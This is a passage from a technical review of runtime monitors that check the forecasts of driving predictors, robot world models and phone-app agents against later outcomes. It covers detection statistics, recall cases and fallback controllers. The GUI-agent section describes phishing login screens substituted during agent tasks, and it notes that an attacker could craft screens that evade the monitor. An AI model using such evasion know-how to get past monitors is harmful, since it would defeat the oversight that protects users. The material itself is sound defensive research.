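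When the threshold was set in advance from the theorem to miss at most 5 per cent of anomalies, the monitor missed 13.9 per cent of the labelled failures. Farid and colleagues explain that the top 5 per cent of predicted costs did not match what the person labelling considered harmful. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35 per cent.

The time-to-collision detector uses no forecasts, yet it scored 0.864. Part of every detector's score may therefore come from recognising dangerous situations rather than bad forecasts. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a similar effect for monitors that check a car's own planned path. The driving command alone identified plans that pointed in the wrong direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. When only strongly curved paths were considered, every monitor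 performed close to chance.

Farid and colleagues also searched 3,890 forecasts from nuPlan and nuScenes, another driving dataset, for interesting failures. Humans drove the cars and there were no collisions. The cost detector flagged 5.4 or 6.4 per cent of the forecasts, depending on its settings, while the position detector flagged 58.5 per cent. In one flagged scene, the predictor forecast that a pedestrian would stand still, but the pedestrian walked quickly towards the car at a crossing. This test had no labels, so the percentages measure only what share of cases an engineer would have to review.

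### Would a better forecast have changed the plan?

The cost detector looks for outcomes that were worse than predicted, so it tends to overlook forecasts that made the car too cautious. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, use *regret*, which covers both kinds of failure:

regret = reward of the best available plan − reward of the plan the robot followed.

Reward is the opposite of cost. The calculation uses what the other road users actually did, so it measures how much reward the robot lost by not knowing their movements in advance.

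The paper illustrates this with three wrong forecasts. In the first scene, the predictor expects parked cars to turn, but the robot's plan is still fine and regret is low. In the second, it expects a stranded truck to move, and the robot hits the truck. In the third, it expects nearby cars to change lanes, and the robot drives inefficiently to avoid them. Regret is high in the last two scenes.

Rewards can be hard to compare between scenes. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that collided with a stopped truck had a regret of 11.4, and one that swerved sharply at a junction had a regret of 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore make each plan's probability proportional to e raised to its reward, and subtract probabilities instead of rewards. The collision then scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

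That ranking has little to do with how bad the two manoeuvres were, even though it looks sensible. With a reward gap of more than 11, the robot's plan is tens of thousands of times less probable than the best one, so the new regret is almost equal to the probability of the best plan. The swerve scores lower by this formula because there were more good alternatives at the junction. A terrible choice can therefore get a low score when there are many good options.

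The team compared the methods on 96 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. Only 35 per cent of the 20 scenarios with the largest position errors were also among the 20 with the highest regret. One scenario had large errors because the predictor kept forecasting that a distant car would change lanes.

The detector by Farid and colleagues flagged every scenario. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the predictor, trained on real traffic, misjudged the simulated drivers so badly that all its predicted rewards were wrong. The number of checks may also have contributed, since the detector could raise a false alarm at many points in a 20-second scenario.

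Regret also helped select training data. The team retrained the predictor on 20 scenarios at a time and measured collision cost in new simulations.

| Scenarios used for retraining | Collision cost in difficult test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

Among the sets of 20 scenarios used for retraining, the high-regret set clearly worked best, although there were only three difficult test scenarios. Retraining on all the data worked better still, so regret is most useful when that would be impractical.

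Regret has two drawbacks as a live monitor. It needs the observed outcome, so it can only be used to evaluate a forecast afterward, and the team calculated it from recordings. It also assumes that other road users would have moved the same way if the robot had followed a different plan. But if the robot had braked, for example, a driver behind it might have braked too.

### Looking for a lasting change

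A planner may also need to detect whether its predictor has become unreliable in general, for example because it has started to snow. A monitor does this by reducing each forecast to one number and tracking these numbers over time.

The usual error measures are the *average displacement error* (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all steps of the path, and the *final displacement error* (FDE), the distance at the last step. The running example uses the FDE of the highest-ranked path. In the earlier example of the braking car, the FDE is 9 metres and the ADE is about 3.2 metres.

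*Quickest change detection* is the branch of statistics that looks for the moment when such a stream changes. Its aim is to keep the detection delay short while limiting how often false alarms occur. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If f is the probability density of normal errors and g the density after the change, the monitor updates a total S with each new error e:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ln(g(e) / f(e))).

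The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. Suppose normal errors average 1 metre, errors after the change average 2 metres, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for an error of e metres is then 4 × (e − 1.5), so errors above 1.5 metres raise S and smaller ones lower it.

| Step | Error (m) | Change in evidence | Total S |
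|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | +3.2 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | +2.0 | 6.4 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes at step 6. The sum resembles the logarithm of the gambler's capital in a test with e-values, except that it never falls below its starting point. A long period of good forecasts therefore cannot delay the alarm, but the monitor will eventually raise a false one. Engineers choose the threshold b so that the average time until a false alarm is acceptably long.

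*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied CUSUM to prediction errors. Two of its researchers, Guo and Su, later found that a single distribution f describes normal errors poorly. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), they fitted the errors of two predictors on three datasets and found a low-error mode and a high-error mode each time. The high-error mode's share ranged from 5.9 per cent of errors on motorways to 42.3 per cent in dense city traffic. Switches between modes did not match visible changes in the number or speed of nearby road users.

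This makes a single threshold hard to choose. A threshold low enough to detect a fault quickly on a motorway will produce false alarms in a city centre.

### Two detectors for changing traffic

The 2025 *mode-aware* detector assigns each new error to the more likely mode and keeps a separate CUSUM total and threshold for each mode. Its AUROC was 0.93 with one predictor and 0.95 with the other, up from 0.87 and 0.89 for a CUSUM that uses a single distribution. But the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.11 and 0.20, because real shifts were rare in the test.

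The detector may also classify a fault as dense traffic if the fault causes errors of similar size, because it infers the mode from the error itself.

DC-MMD, a 2026 detector by Guo and Su, divides the stream into blocks of 50 errors and compares each block with errors recorded in normal conditions, without assigning modes. It compares pairs of consecutive errors, which reveal changes in the switching pattern. For example, "low, low, low, high, high, high" and "low, high, low, high, low, high" contain the same errors but different pairs.

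For each block, the detector calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions. It subtracts a fixed offset from the MMD and adds the result to a CUSUM total. The detector needs no prior description of how errors will look after a change. However, a block recorded entirely in dense traffic may look abnormal even if the predictor is working as usual.

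The table shows the AUROC on each dataset. The first two methods judge errors one at a time, and the others accumulate evidence.

| Detector | Motorway (NGSIM) | Mixed city traffic (nuScenes) | Dense city traffic (ApolloScape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian mixture score | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Classical CUSUM | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| CUSUM with a Gaussian mixture | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
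| Mode-aware CUSUM | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| DC-MMD | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

DC-MMD performed best on all three datasets, and every method that accumulated evidence benefited from it. All of them did worse in dense traffic, where large errors are normal. If the threshold is low enough to detect 95 per cent of the shifted cases, DC-MMD also flags 24 per cent of the normal ones on motorways and 39 per cent in dense traffic.

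The shifts in these tests were artificial. For the 2026 paper, the researchers moved recorded positions by up to 1 metre, and half a metre on average, which raised the mean ADE from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They presented these changes as stand-ins for snow, sensor faults and emergency vehicles, but did not test recordings of such events. The 2025 paper used perturbations designed to mislead the predictor. Real snow might cause smaller errors or build up gradually.

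DC-MMD's false-alarm guarantee is that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold. This requires the total to drift downwards in normal conditions. The paper sets the offset to the average MMD of normal blocks and states that this produces such a drift, but subtracting the average leaves an average change of zero. An engineer would need a larger offset, which would slow detection.

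### Does the reported delay include the horizon?

The reported delays do not include the wait for the positions needed to compute an error. Both papers number errors by the step at which the predictor issues the forecast, but the 2026 paper's formula for the ADE at step t uses positions up to step t + L, where L is the horizon. The error for step t therefore cannot be computed until step t + L. Both papers measure the delay as the number of steps in the error stream between the change and the alarm, without adding the horizon.

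The mode-aware detector's delay was 8.2 steps when the researchers gave it the distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps when they did not. In the running example, those delays are 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, so with the 3-second horizon the alarms would come 3.8 and 4.2 seconds after the first affected forecast. A monitor could raise the alarm sooner by checking the early points of each path as they come due, but errors there are usually smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

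The false alarm rate in the same test was about 0.035. The paper defines this rate as one divided by the average number of steps to a false alarm. If the reported figure follows that definition, the detector raised a false alarm about every 29 steps, or about every three seconds in the running example. A separate simulation with randomly switching modes gave a better balance, with a delay of 11.2 steps and a false alarm about every 2,200 steps.

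The reported delay of 17.5 steps for DC-MMD is harder to interpret, because the published algorithm can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block. If a change comes at the start of a block, the delay is about 50 steps, and even with changes at random moments the average would be about 25. A note in the paper mentions a sliding window, so the researchers may have tested a version that checks more often. Until that is clear, the AUROC results are better evidence for DC-MMD than the reported delay.

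### A bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes the collision to a wrong motion forecast. The car had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software still treated the hidden front as moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

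Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports that the impact was at about 10 miles per hour and caused no injuries, and that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear.

The rear section was visible, so a forecast monitor could have compared the section's predicted and actual positions. Neither document gives the speeds or the timing of the forecasts, but an example shows roughly when a monitor could have detected the error. If the bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the software keeps predicting its original speed, a forecast issued half a second after the braking starts is wrong by 2 metres one second later. A monitor that checks every point on the path can detect the error then, 1.5 seconds after the bus began to brake.

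A monitor that checks only the 3-second endpoint would also register misses at about that time. But those forecasts were made before the bus braked, when even a good predictor might have forecast that it would continue, so the misses would not show that the software was failing to account for what the bus was doing.

Either monitor would have needed a direct measurement of the rear section, because a track that assumed the rear was following the front could have had the same error as the forecast. The records do not show whether an alarm after 1.5 seconds would have left enough room to stop.

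A log of refuted forecasts might have exposed the fault before the collision if the same error had already occurred without a crash. Cruise had introduced the fault with a software release on 12 January, 70 days before the collision, and its cars met such buses every day. But Cruise's simulations suggested that similar collisions were extremely unlikely, so there may have been few earlier errors to find. The company installed a fix on all its cars within two days.

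Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes another case, in which a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car struck the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo car struck the same pickup. The report identifies wrong forecasts of a towed vehicle's motion as the defect. A late verdict from the first car could have reached the second in time to warn it, if the monitor had refuted the forecast and the cars had shared such verdicts.

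## How well does this work on learned world models?

A trajectory predictor forecasts positions, so a monitor can measure its errors in metres. A world model may instead forecast a camera image, or thousands of numbers that summarise one, which makes it much less clear what counts as a large error. The basic check is easier to follow when an engineer has written the model as equations.

### ModelPlex and the water tank

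A safety proof about a machine is a proof about a model of that machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that the proof covers the machine only as far as the model is adequate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) works out what a monitor must check for the proof to apply to the current run.

The example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller sets the net inflow f at least once every ε seconds. In the model, the level changes by f per second, and the controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the controller runs again. A proof shows that every run of this model is safe.

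A real tank may leak or have a stuck valve. The monitor therefore compares successive measurements. If the level goes from x to x⁺ in t⁺ seconds with a flow of f⁺, it requires that

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the controller chose a permitted flow;
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so the level changed as the flow implies;
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

The second condition checks a forecast. Suppose the maximum level is 10, ε is 1 second, the level is 9 and the flow is 0.5. The model predicts a level of 9.4 after 0.8 seconds. If the sensor then reads 9.7, the monitor reports a violation, although the tank is not yet full. A monitor that checked only whether the level was below 10 would raise no alarm until the tank had overflowed.

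Mitsch and Platzer derive such conditions automatically with a theorem prover. They also prove that if a run starts in a state the safety proof covers and every pair of successive measurements passes, the present state is safe. A separate *prediction monitor* checks whether the system could become unsafe in the next control cycle if it deviates from the model by up to a stated amount. If it could, a fail-safe controller takes over. No guarantee about the next cycle is possible without a limit on the deviation.

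Real sensor readings would almost never satisfy the exact equation for x⁺, so the model has to include measurement noise and disturbances. The monitor then accepts a range of levels. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies it to robots and notes that the monitor must check every variable that the model allows to change.

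### Digital twins

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular machine that receives the same inputs and should behave the same way. *Leveraging Runtime Verification for the Monitoring of Digital Twins* (Hallé, Soueidi and Falcone, 2023) proposes two ways to detect when the copy and the original diverge.

An engineer can identify properties that hold in every run of the digital twin and then monitor the real machine for them. If the machine violates a property, it has behaved in a way the twin could not, and the monitor can detect this without running the twin. However, unless the properties capture all of the twin's behaviour, the machine can satisfy them and still diverge from the twin. The alternative is to run the twin alongside the machine and compare their outputs.

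Those outputs will differ even if the twin is good. Sensors are noisy, nearly simultaneous events may appear in a different order, and the twin may leave out details that affect what the machine does. Hallé and colleagues suggest either tolerating small differences, for example by comparing running averages, or letting the twin produce several possible outputs and requiring the machine to match one of them. The 2-metre tolerance in the running example follows the first idea, and a predictor's set of candidate paths resembles the second. They don't test either method in the paper.

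### What changes when the model is learned

A safety proof applies to a tank that passes ModelPlex's checks. A learned world model usually has no such proof, so passing a check shows only that the model's forecast was right that time.

There is also no agreed way to measure the error. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines world models broadly enough to include those that predict pixels, object positions, learned features or only rewards. Pixels are easy to compare but misleading. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel, although it may not affect the robot's task. The robot may also fail its task because it dropped a small screw, which changes hardly any pixels.

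Many monitors therefore compare *features*, the numbers that an image encoder computes from a picture. Similar scenes usually have similar features, but the encoder's training determines how much a given difference between scenes changes them. An engineer can't interpret a distance of 0.4 between two sets of features without knowing what distances are normal for that encoder.

The distance between forecast and outcome tends to grow with the horizon. To forecast several steps ahead, a world model usually feeds its own predictions back in as input, so its errors can accumulate. A single threshold for all horizons would then raise false alarms on long forecasts or miss errors in short ones.

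### How CheckVLA works

In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that deals with both problems. It watches a robot controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their model outputs 50 actions at a time, which the robot carries out at ten per second. The model takes in no new images during those five seconds, so if a mug slips out of the gripper, the arm continues as if the mug were still there.

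The monitor does receive new images, and it uses them as follows:

1. A separate world model, which no longer changes after training, predicts the features of the next few images from the latest image and the actions to which the robot has committed.
2. When the next image arrives, the monitor measures the distance d between its features and the predicted ones.
3. It standardises this distance as (d − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for forecasts of the same length in successful runs.
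4. A small neural network combines the recent standardised distances into a risk score between 0 and 1. It also takes into account how far the robot has got through its 50 actions and a summary of earlier events.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction, the vision-language-action model generates new actions from the current image.

Step 3 makes forecasts of different lengths comparable. In a hypothetical case, one-step forecasts have a mean distance of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while three-step forecasts have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A distance of 0.20 is then five standard deviations above the mean for a one-step forecast but average for a three-step one.

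The monitor nearly always uses one-step forecasts, because every new image restarts the prediction. It needs longer ones only when an image is lost, a calculation runs late or the robot switches to new actions. CheckVLA's horizon is therefore usually 0.1 seconds, and its results provide little evidence about how to check a world model that forecasts several seconds ahead.

Generating new actions takes about three steps, during which the robot continues with the old ones. In the paper's illustration, an object slips at step 15, the risk score crosses the threshold at step 20, and the new actions begin at step 23. Without the monitor, the robot would not respond until step 50. Once the robot changes its actions, the monitor discards every forecast that depended on the old ones, because there will never be an outcome to check those forecasts against.

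### What the guarantee covers

Episodes average about 390 steps, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at each step could cause a false alarm in almost every episode. Liu and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole episodes. For each successful calibration episode, they record the highest risk score, measured relative to what is normal at each step. They then set the threshold so that at most 5 per cent of new successful episodes should ever exceed it.

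The guarantee covers only unnecessary first interventions. It does not limit how many failures the monitor misses or make the new actions safe. It stops applying after the first intervention, because the monitor never intervened in the calibration episodes. Like other conformal guarantees, it also requires new episodes to resemble the calibration episodes. In tests on 1,800 episodes, the rate of unnecessary first interventions was 4.8 per cent.

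### Does checking the forecast help the robot?

All of CheckVLA's results come from RoboCasa365, a simulator of kitchen tasks. Across 50 tasks, the complete system succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time. A version that generated new actions about as often, but at regular intervals, succeeded 27.6 per cent of the time.

Less than half of this difference, 3.9 percentage points, came from replacing the regular schedule with the monitor's alarms. Adjusting how much of the old plan to keep, which also uses the risk score, added 2.6 points, and giving the system a memory of earlier events added 2.0. The success rate on unfamiliar multi-stage tasks was still only 10.2 per cent.

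A second experiment tested the monitor more directly by disturbing the robot 1,080 times, for example by pushing it or moving an object. *Timely recall* is the share of disturbances where the alarm came after the disturbance began, but while new actions could still rescue the task. Every detector in the table had a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Detector | Actual false alarms | Timely recall | Task success |
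|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 4.8% | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Best detector based on the robot's own policy | 5.1% | 68.6% | 43.7% |
| Monitor without the history of residuals | 5.0% | 66.1% | 41.2% |
| Forecasts not restarted from new images | 5.4% | 62.8% | 38.7% |
| World model that ignores actions | 5.3% | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| World model trained with shuffled actions | 5.1% | 37.9% | 31.0% |

The last two rows show how much the forecast depends on knowing the actions. A large change in the image is expected if the robot has just moved its arm, but suspicious if the arm should be still. The second and third rows show that a single residual is weak evidence here too. Without its history, the monitor did slightly worse than a detector that used the features of the robot's own policy instead of forecasts.

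In undisturbed runs, Liu and colleagues also found that episodes with low policy uncertainty but a high risk score made up 25 per cent of the total and 48 per cent of the failures, so the monitor often flagged failures when the policy's uncertainty was low. Another quarter of the failures had low scores on both measures.

The same figures imply that about 24 per cent of the successful episodes had a high risk score, although the alarm threshold was meant to give false alarms in only 5 per cent. The analysis may have used a different threshold or an unusual selection of episodes.

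### Checking the next screen

The second monitor checks software agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a login screen. This screen is normal after the agent taps "Sign in", but after a tap on "View order" it may be an attempt to steal a password. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases by looking only at the screen, so it needs a forecast of what should follow the tap.

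Their world model, LGWM, predicts the features of the next screen from the current screen and the action. The monitor then calculates

score = 1 − cos(predicted features, observed features),

where the cosine is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction. The check takes 17 milliseconds. It comes after the screen has appeared but before the agent types anything, so this late verdict can still prevent the harm.

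Most taps change only a small part of the screen, so a model could score well in training by copying the rest. The team therefore gave changed areas eight times the weight of unchanged ones. They then tested the model by ranking about 100 real screens by how close each was to the forecast. The true next screen came first in 68.3 per cent of cases, compared with 44.6 per cent for a baseline that returned the outcome of the most similar transition in the training data, so the model had learned more than a collection of past examples.

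The main test used 222 pairs in which the same login screen appeared once as a normal outcome and once in place of the real outcome. LGWM's score had an AUROC of 0.987. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 0.995. Two other world models generated the next screen as code, and Gemini judged whether it matched the actual screen. They reached 0.885 and 0.870 and took more than 90 seconds per forecast.

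The test is easier than detecting a real attack for two reasons. The false login screens came from unrelated recordings, so many probably looked out of place in the app, whereas an attacker would try to imitate it. A detector trained only on the screen before the tap also reached 0.796, so some cases could be solved without a forecast, presumably because login screens tend to follow certain kinds of screen.

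LGWM's results also show why distances from different encoders cannot be compared. The similarity between forecast and outcome ten steps ahead was 0.562 for the full model and 0.612 for a smaller version with much less training. The smaller model is not necessarily the better forecaster, because each similarity was computed with that model's own encoder.

### Testing forecasts for actions not taken

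In a simulator, an engineer can check the forecasts for actions the agent did not take. Liu and colleagues restored saved simulator states and, from each one, ran the robot's actual action and four alternatives under the same physical conditions.

Let D(a, b) be the distance between the forecast for action a and the outcome of action b. The world model passes the test for actions 0 and 1 if

D(0, 0) + D(1, 1) < D(0, 1) + D(1, 0),

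which means that the forecasts fit their own outcomes better than each other's. CheckVLA's world model generally passed, so its forecasts do depend on the actions.

A real app or robot can't return to an earlier moment to try a different action, but a weaker test is possible on recordings. Zhang and colleagues compared LGWM's forecast for the recorded action with its forecast for a different one. The forecast for the recorded action was closer to what happened in 89 per cent of cases when the alternative was another type of action, such as a scroll instead of a tap, and in 80 per cent when the alternative was a tap on another target. When the alternative was the same tap moved by 5 per cent of the screen, this fell to 62 per cent, not far above chance. The test shows that the forecast responds to the action, but not that the forecast for the other action was right.

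### Monitors that do not wait for the outcome

Some monitors use a world model without checking its forecasts. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) feed predicted features into a network that estimates whether a robot's task will fail. They train the network on past runs labelled as successes or failures. The monitor never compares a forecast with the later image, but that image does influence the next forecast. The network could therefore learn to detect sudden changes between forecasts, much like the revision tests described earlier.

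Foresight had an AUROC of 0.76 on simulated household tasks that averaged 8,557 steps, against 0.72 for the best alternative. On real robots, it did best in three of four settings, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.93. These figures use the highest score from the whole run, so an alarm counts as correct even if it came after the failure was obvious.

*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to read the internal state of an existing world model. On tasks from its training set, FARM had an average AUROC of 0.84, against 0.78 for a similar network that read the robot policy's features. On three new tasks, FARM's AUROC fell to 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 of a method that only compared the overlapping parts of successive action plans and used no examples of failure. After training on 35 labelled runs of each new task, FARM reached 0.74.

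FARM transferred unevenly to real robots. On 778 runs of a Franka robot arm, it scored 0.52, close to guessing, before further training on that robot and 0.76 afterward. Pei and colleagues also cite a detector for two-armed robots that uses the world model's uncertainty. Like FARM's score, such uncertainty can give at most an early warning.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal logic to image features. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as an empty gripper. The statement "the gripper is empty" counts as true if the features of the current image are close enough to those of a reference image. Operators such as "always" and "until" combine these statements as they do in ordinary temporal logic.

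In one example from Kapoor and colleagues, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The requirement that the gripper always be empty fails at the fourth image, when the gripper grasps the object. The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.82 across three simulated manipulation settings but was only 0.59 on a block-sorting task. Kapoor and colleagues note that the method depends on whether the encoder separates the situations that matter.

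Embedding Temporal Logic checks what the camera shows, not what a model predicted. An engineer could change that by replacing the reference image with the world model's forecast for the present moment. If r means that the distance exceeds the threshold for that horizon, the formula

G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r)

requires that the monitor never refute three forecasts in a row. Kapoor and colleagues did not test this use. SplitLTL could apply formulas to the predicted features themselves, but it would not compare them with the observed ones.

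| Monitor | What it evaluates | Compares forecasts with later outcomes? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex | Change between two measurements | Yes | Equations and a safety proof |
| CheckVLA | Predicted and observed features | Yes | Recorded successes, failures and disturbances |
| LGWM | Predicted and observed features | Yes | Recorded screens and actions |
| Foresight | Predicted features | No | Runs labelled as success or failure |
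| FARM | The world model's internal state | No | Runs labelled as success or failure |
| Embedding Temporal Logic | Observed features and reference images | No | Reference images and calibrated thresholds |

### What caused the residual?

The monitors for trajectory forecasts treat a large residual as evidence against the predictor. CheckVLA and LGWM instead treat the forecast as reliable and a large residual as a sign that something has gone wrong in the world. The residual alone does not distinguish a bad forecast from a problem in the world.

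If a world model predicts that a robot will be holding a mug but the next image does not match, other evidence may help explain why.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The mug slipped | The gripper's force sensor registers no object |
| The arm did not carry out the command | The joint sensors disagree with the commanded position |
| Somebody knocked the camera | A second camera shows the mug in the gripper |
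| The world model is wrong | The other sensors confirm the image, and the same error recurs when the task goes well |
| Somebody altered the image | A second camera disagrees, and the first shows no sign of physical damage |

The error may also have started before the forecast. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, divide the process into observation, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle it cannot see. If its memory loses the obstacle's position, the world model may wrongly predict a clear path, and retraining the predictor would not fix the fault. The paper also distinguishes accidental faults from deliberate attacks, because they have different causes even when their effects look alike.

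The direction of the residual can provide some information that its size does not. In the GUI tests, the size of LGWM's residual could not distinguish malicious login screens from harmless but unexpected ones (AUROC 0.513). A linear classifier that also used the direction reached 0.953 after training on labelled examples. Both kinds of surprise came from swapping screens, so the classifier learned what kind of screen had replaced the expected one, not how to recognise the world model's own mistakes.

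A monitor can sometimes respond to a mismatch without knowing its cause. ModelPlex switches to a fail-safe controller whether a valve has failed or a sensor is wrong. CheckVLA requests new actions, which rarely does much damage if the alarm was false. Its interventions caused failures in 2.1 per cent of the undisturbed episodes that would otherwise have succeeded. Retraining the world model does require knowing the cause, because if the camera was at fault, the model would learn from false outcomes.

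A small residual can also mislead, because a shared encoder can hide errors just as a shared tracker can. If the encoder cannot detect a glass door, the monitor will confirm a forecast of a clear path. An attacker could exploit this by designing a screen whose features match the forecast. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be harder than copying a normal login screen, but they have not measured how much harder.

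## How should late verdicts feed into oversight?

A car travelling at 15 metres per second takes 3 seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it stops 3.3 seconds and 27 metres after an alarm. The late verdict on a 3-second forecast arrives when the car has driven 45 metres since the forecast. If the forecast showed a clear road at that point but another car is standing there, the verdict arrives as the car hits it.

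To stop in time, the car needs the alarm within 1.2 seconds of the forecast being issued, while it still has 27 metres to go. The system can therefore use early verdicts to choose its present action and late ones to decide how far to trust later forecasts. Late verdicts on very short forecasts can also guide the present action, because a position forecast for half a second ahead can be checked while there is still time to brake.

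The evidence for the possible responses is uneven:

| Response | Verdict that triggers it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a backup controller | Early | Experiments with injected faults |
| Keep a recovery plan feasible | Early | Proof and simulations, for a monitor of perception |
| Plan for the worst case during a delay | None needed | Proof and simulations |
| Widen safety margins | Late | Simulations |
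| Reweight predictors | Late | Theory and recorded driving |
| Shorten the trusted horizon | Late | Argument |
| Withdraw permissions | Late | Argument |
| Renew assurance after retraining | Late | Statistical theory and argument |

### Switching to a backup controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called the *Simplex architecture*. A complex, unverified controller runs the system. When a monitor detects an imminent violation of the safety limits, the system switches control to a verified backup. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

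The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still bring the system to safety. Engineers therefore certify a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which the backup is sure to do this. If the certified region is too small, the monitor interrupts the complex controller more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by calculating the region for the current situation and choosing among several backups. Their design kept a path-following robot safe when they injected faults.

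A refuted forecast could trigger a switch to the backup before the physical state looks dangerous. But many wrong forecasts are harmless, so the monitor should switch only if the current plan depends on the refuted forecast. The backup must also work without the suspect predictor.

### Keeping a way out

A backup is useless if the system has already driven or flown into a position from which it cannot recover. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, prevent this with a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. Their controller works as follows:

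1. At each step, it computes a normal plan and a recovery plan that begin with the same action.
2. The recovery plan must end in a *recovery set*, where the system can stay safe without its learned component. For a delivery drone, this could mean having landed away from roads.
3. If the monitor raises no alarm, the controller carries out the shared action and plans again.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm, the controller follows the recovery plan from the previous step.

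In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road. It slowed down and crossed only once it had found a plan that would let it land safely on the far side. A drone whose controller looked for a recovery plan only after its vision failed came down in the road.

The monitor in this work judges a neural network's estimate of the present state. Sinha and colleagues calibrate it on the first moment of failure in each recorded run, which avoids the problem of correlated checks within a run. They prove that the system stays within its limits for the whole run with a probability of at least

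1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV,

where δ is the risk level chosen for the monitor, N is the number of calibration runs in which perception failed, and TV is the total variation distance between the failures in calibration and those in use. With 99 recorded failures and δ = 0.04, the guarantee is 95 per cent if TV is zero.

TV is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the engineer collects the calibration runs with the same controller, supervised by a person or system that has access to the true state. If conditions change, the guarantee weakens by an amount that nobody can bound tightly without further assumptions. A useful 95 per cent guarantee requires at least 20 recorded failures. If perception fails in one run in 1,000, collecting them takes about 20,000 runs. The engineer can reduce that number by provoking failures, but these may differ from natural ones.

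Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its neural network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain and snow. When the monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the monitor raised almost no false alarms in 900 test runs at a total risk level of 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 per cent of the interrupted runs would otherwise have ended in failure. The method provides no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

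A car could apply the same idea to forecasts, although the paper does not test this. Suppose two cars drive at 15 metres per second. The front car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, which would stop it in 14 metres. The rear car needs 27 metres to stop, so a gap of at least 13 metres leaves it room for an emergency stop whatever the predictor forecasts. The planner can still use forecasts to choose a comfortable speed, and a wrong forecast leads to harsh braking instead of a crash.

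### Shielding under delayed observation

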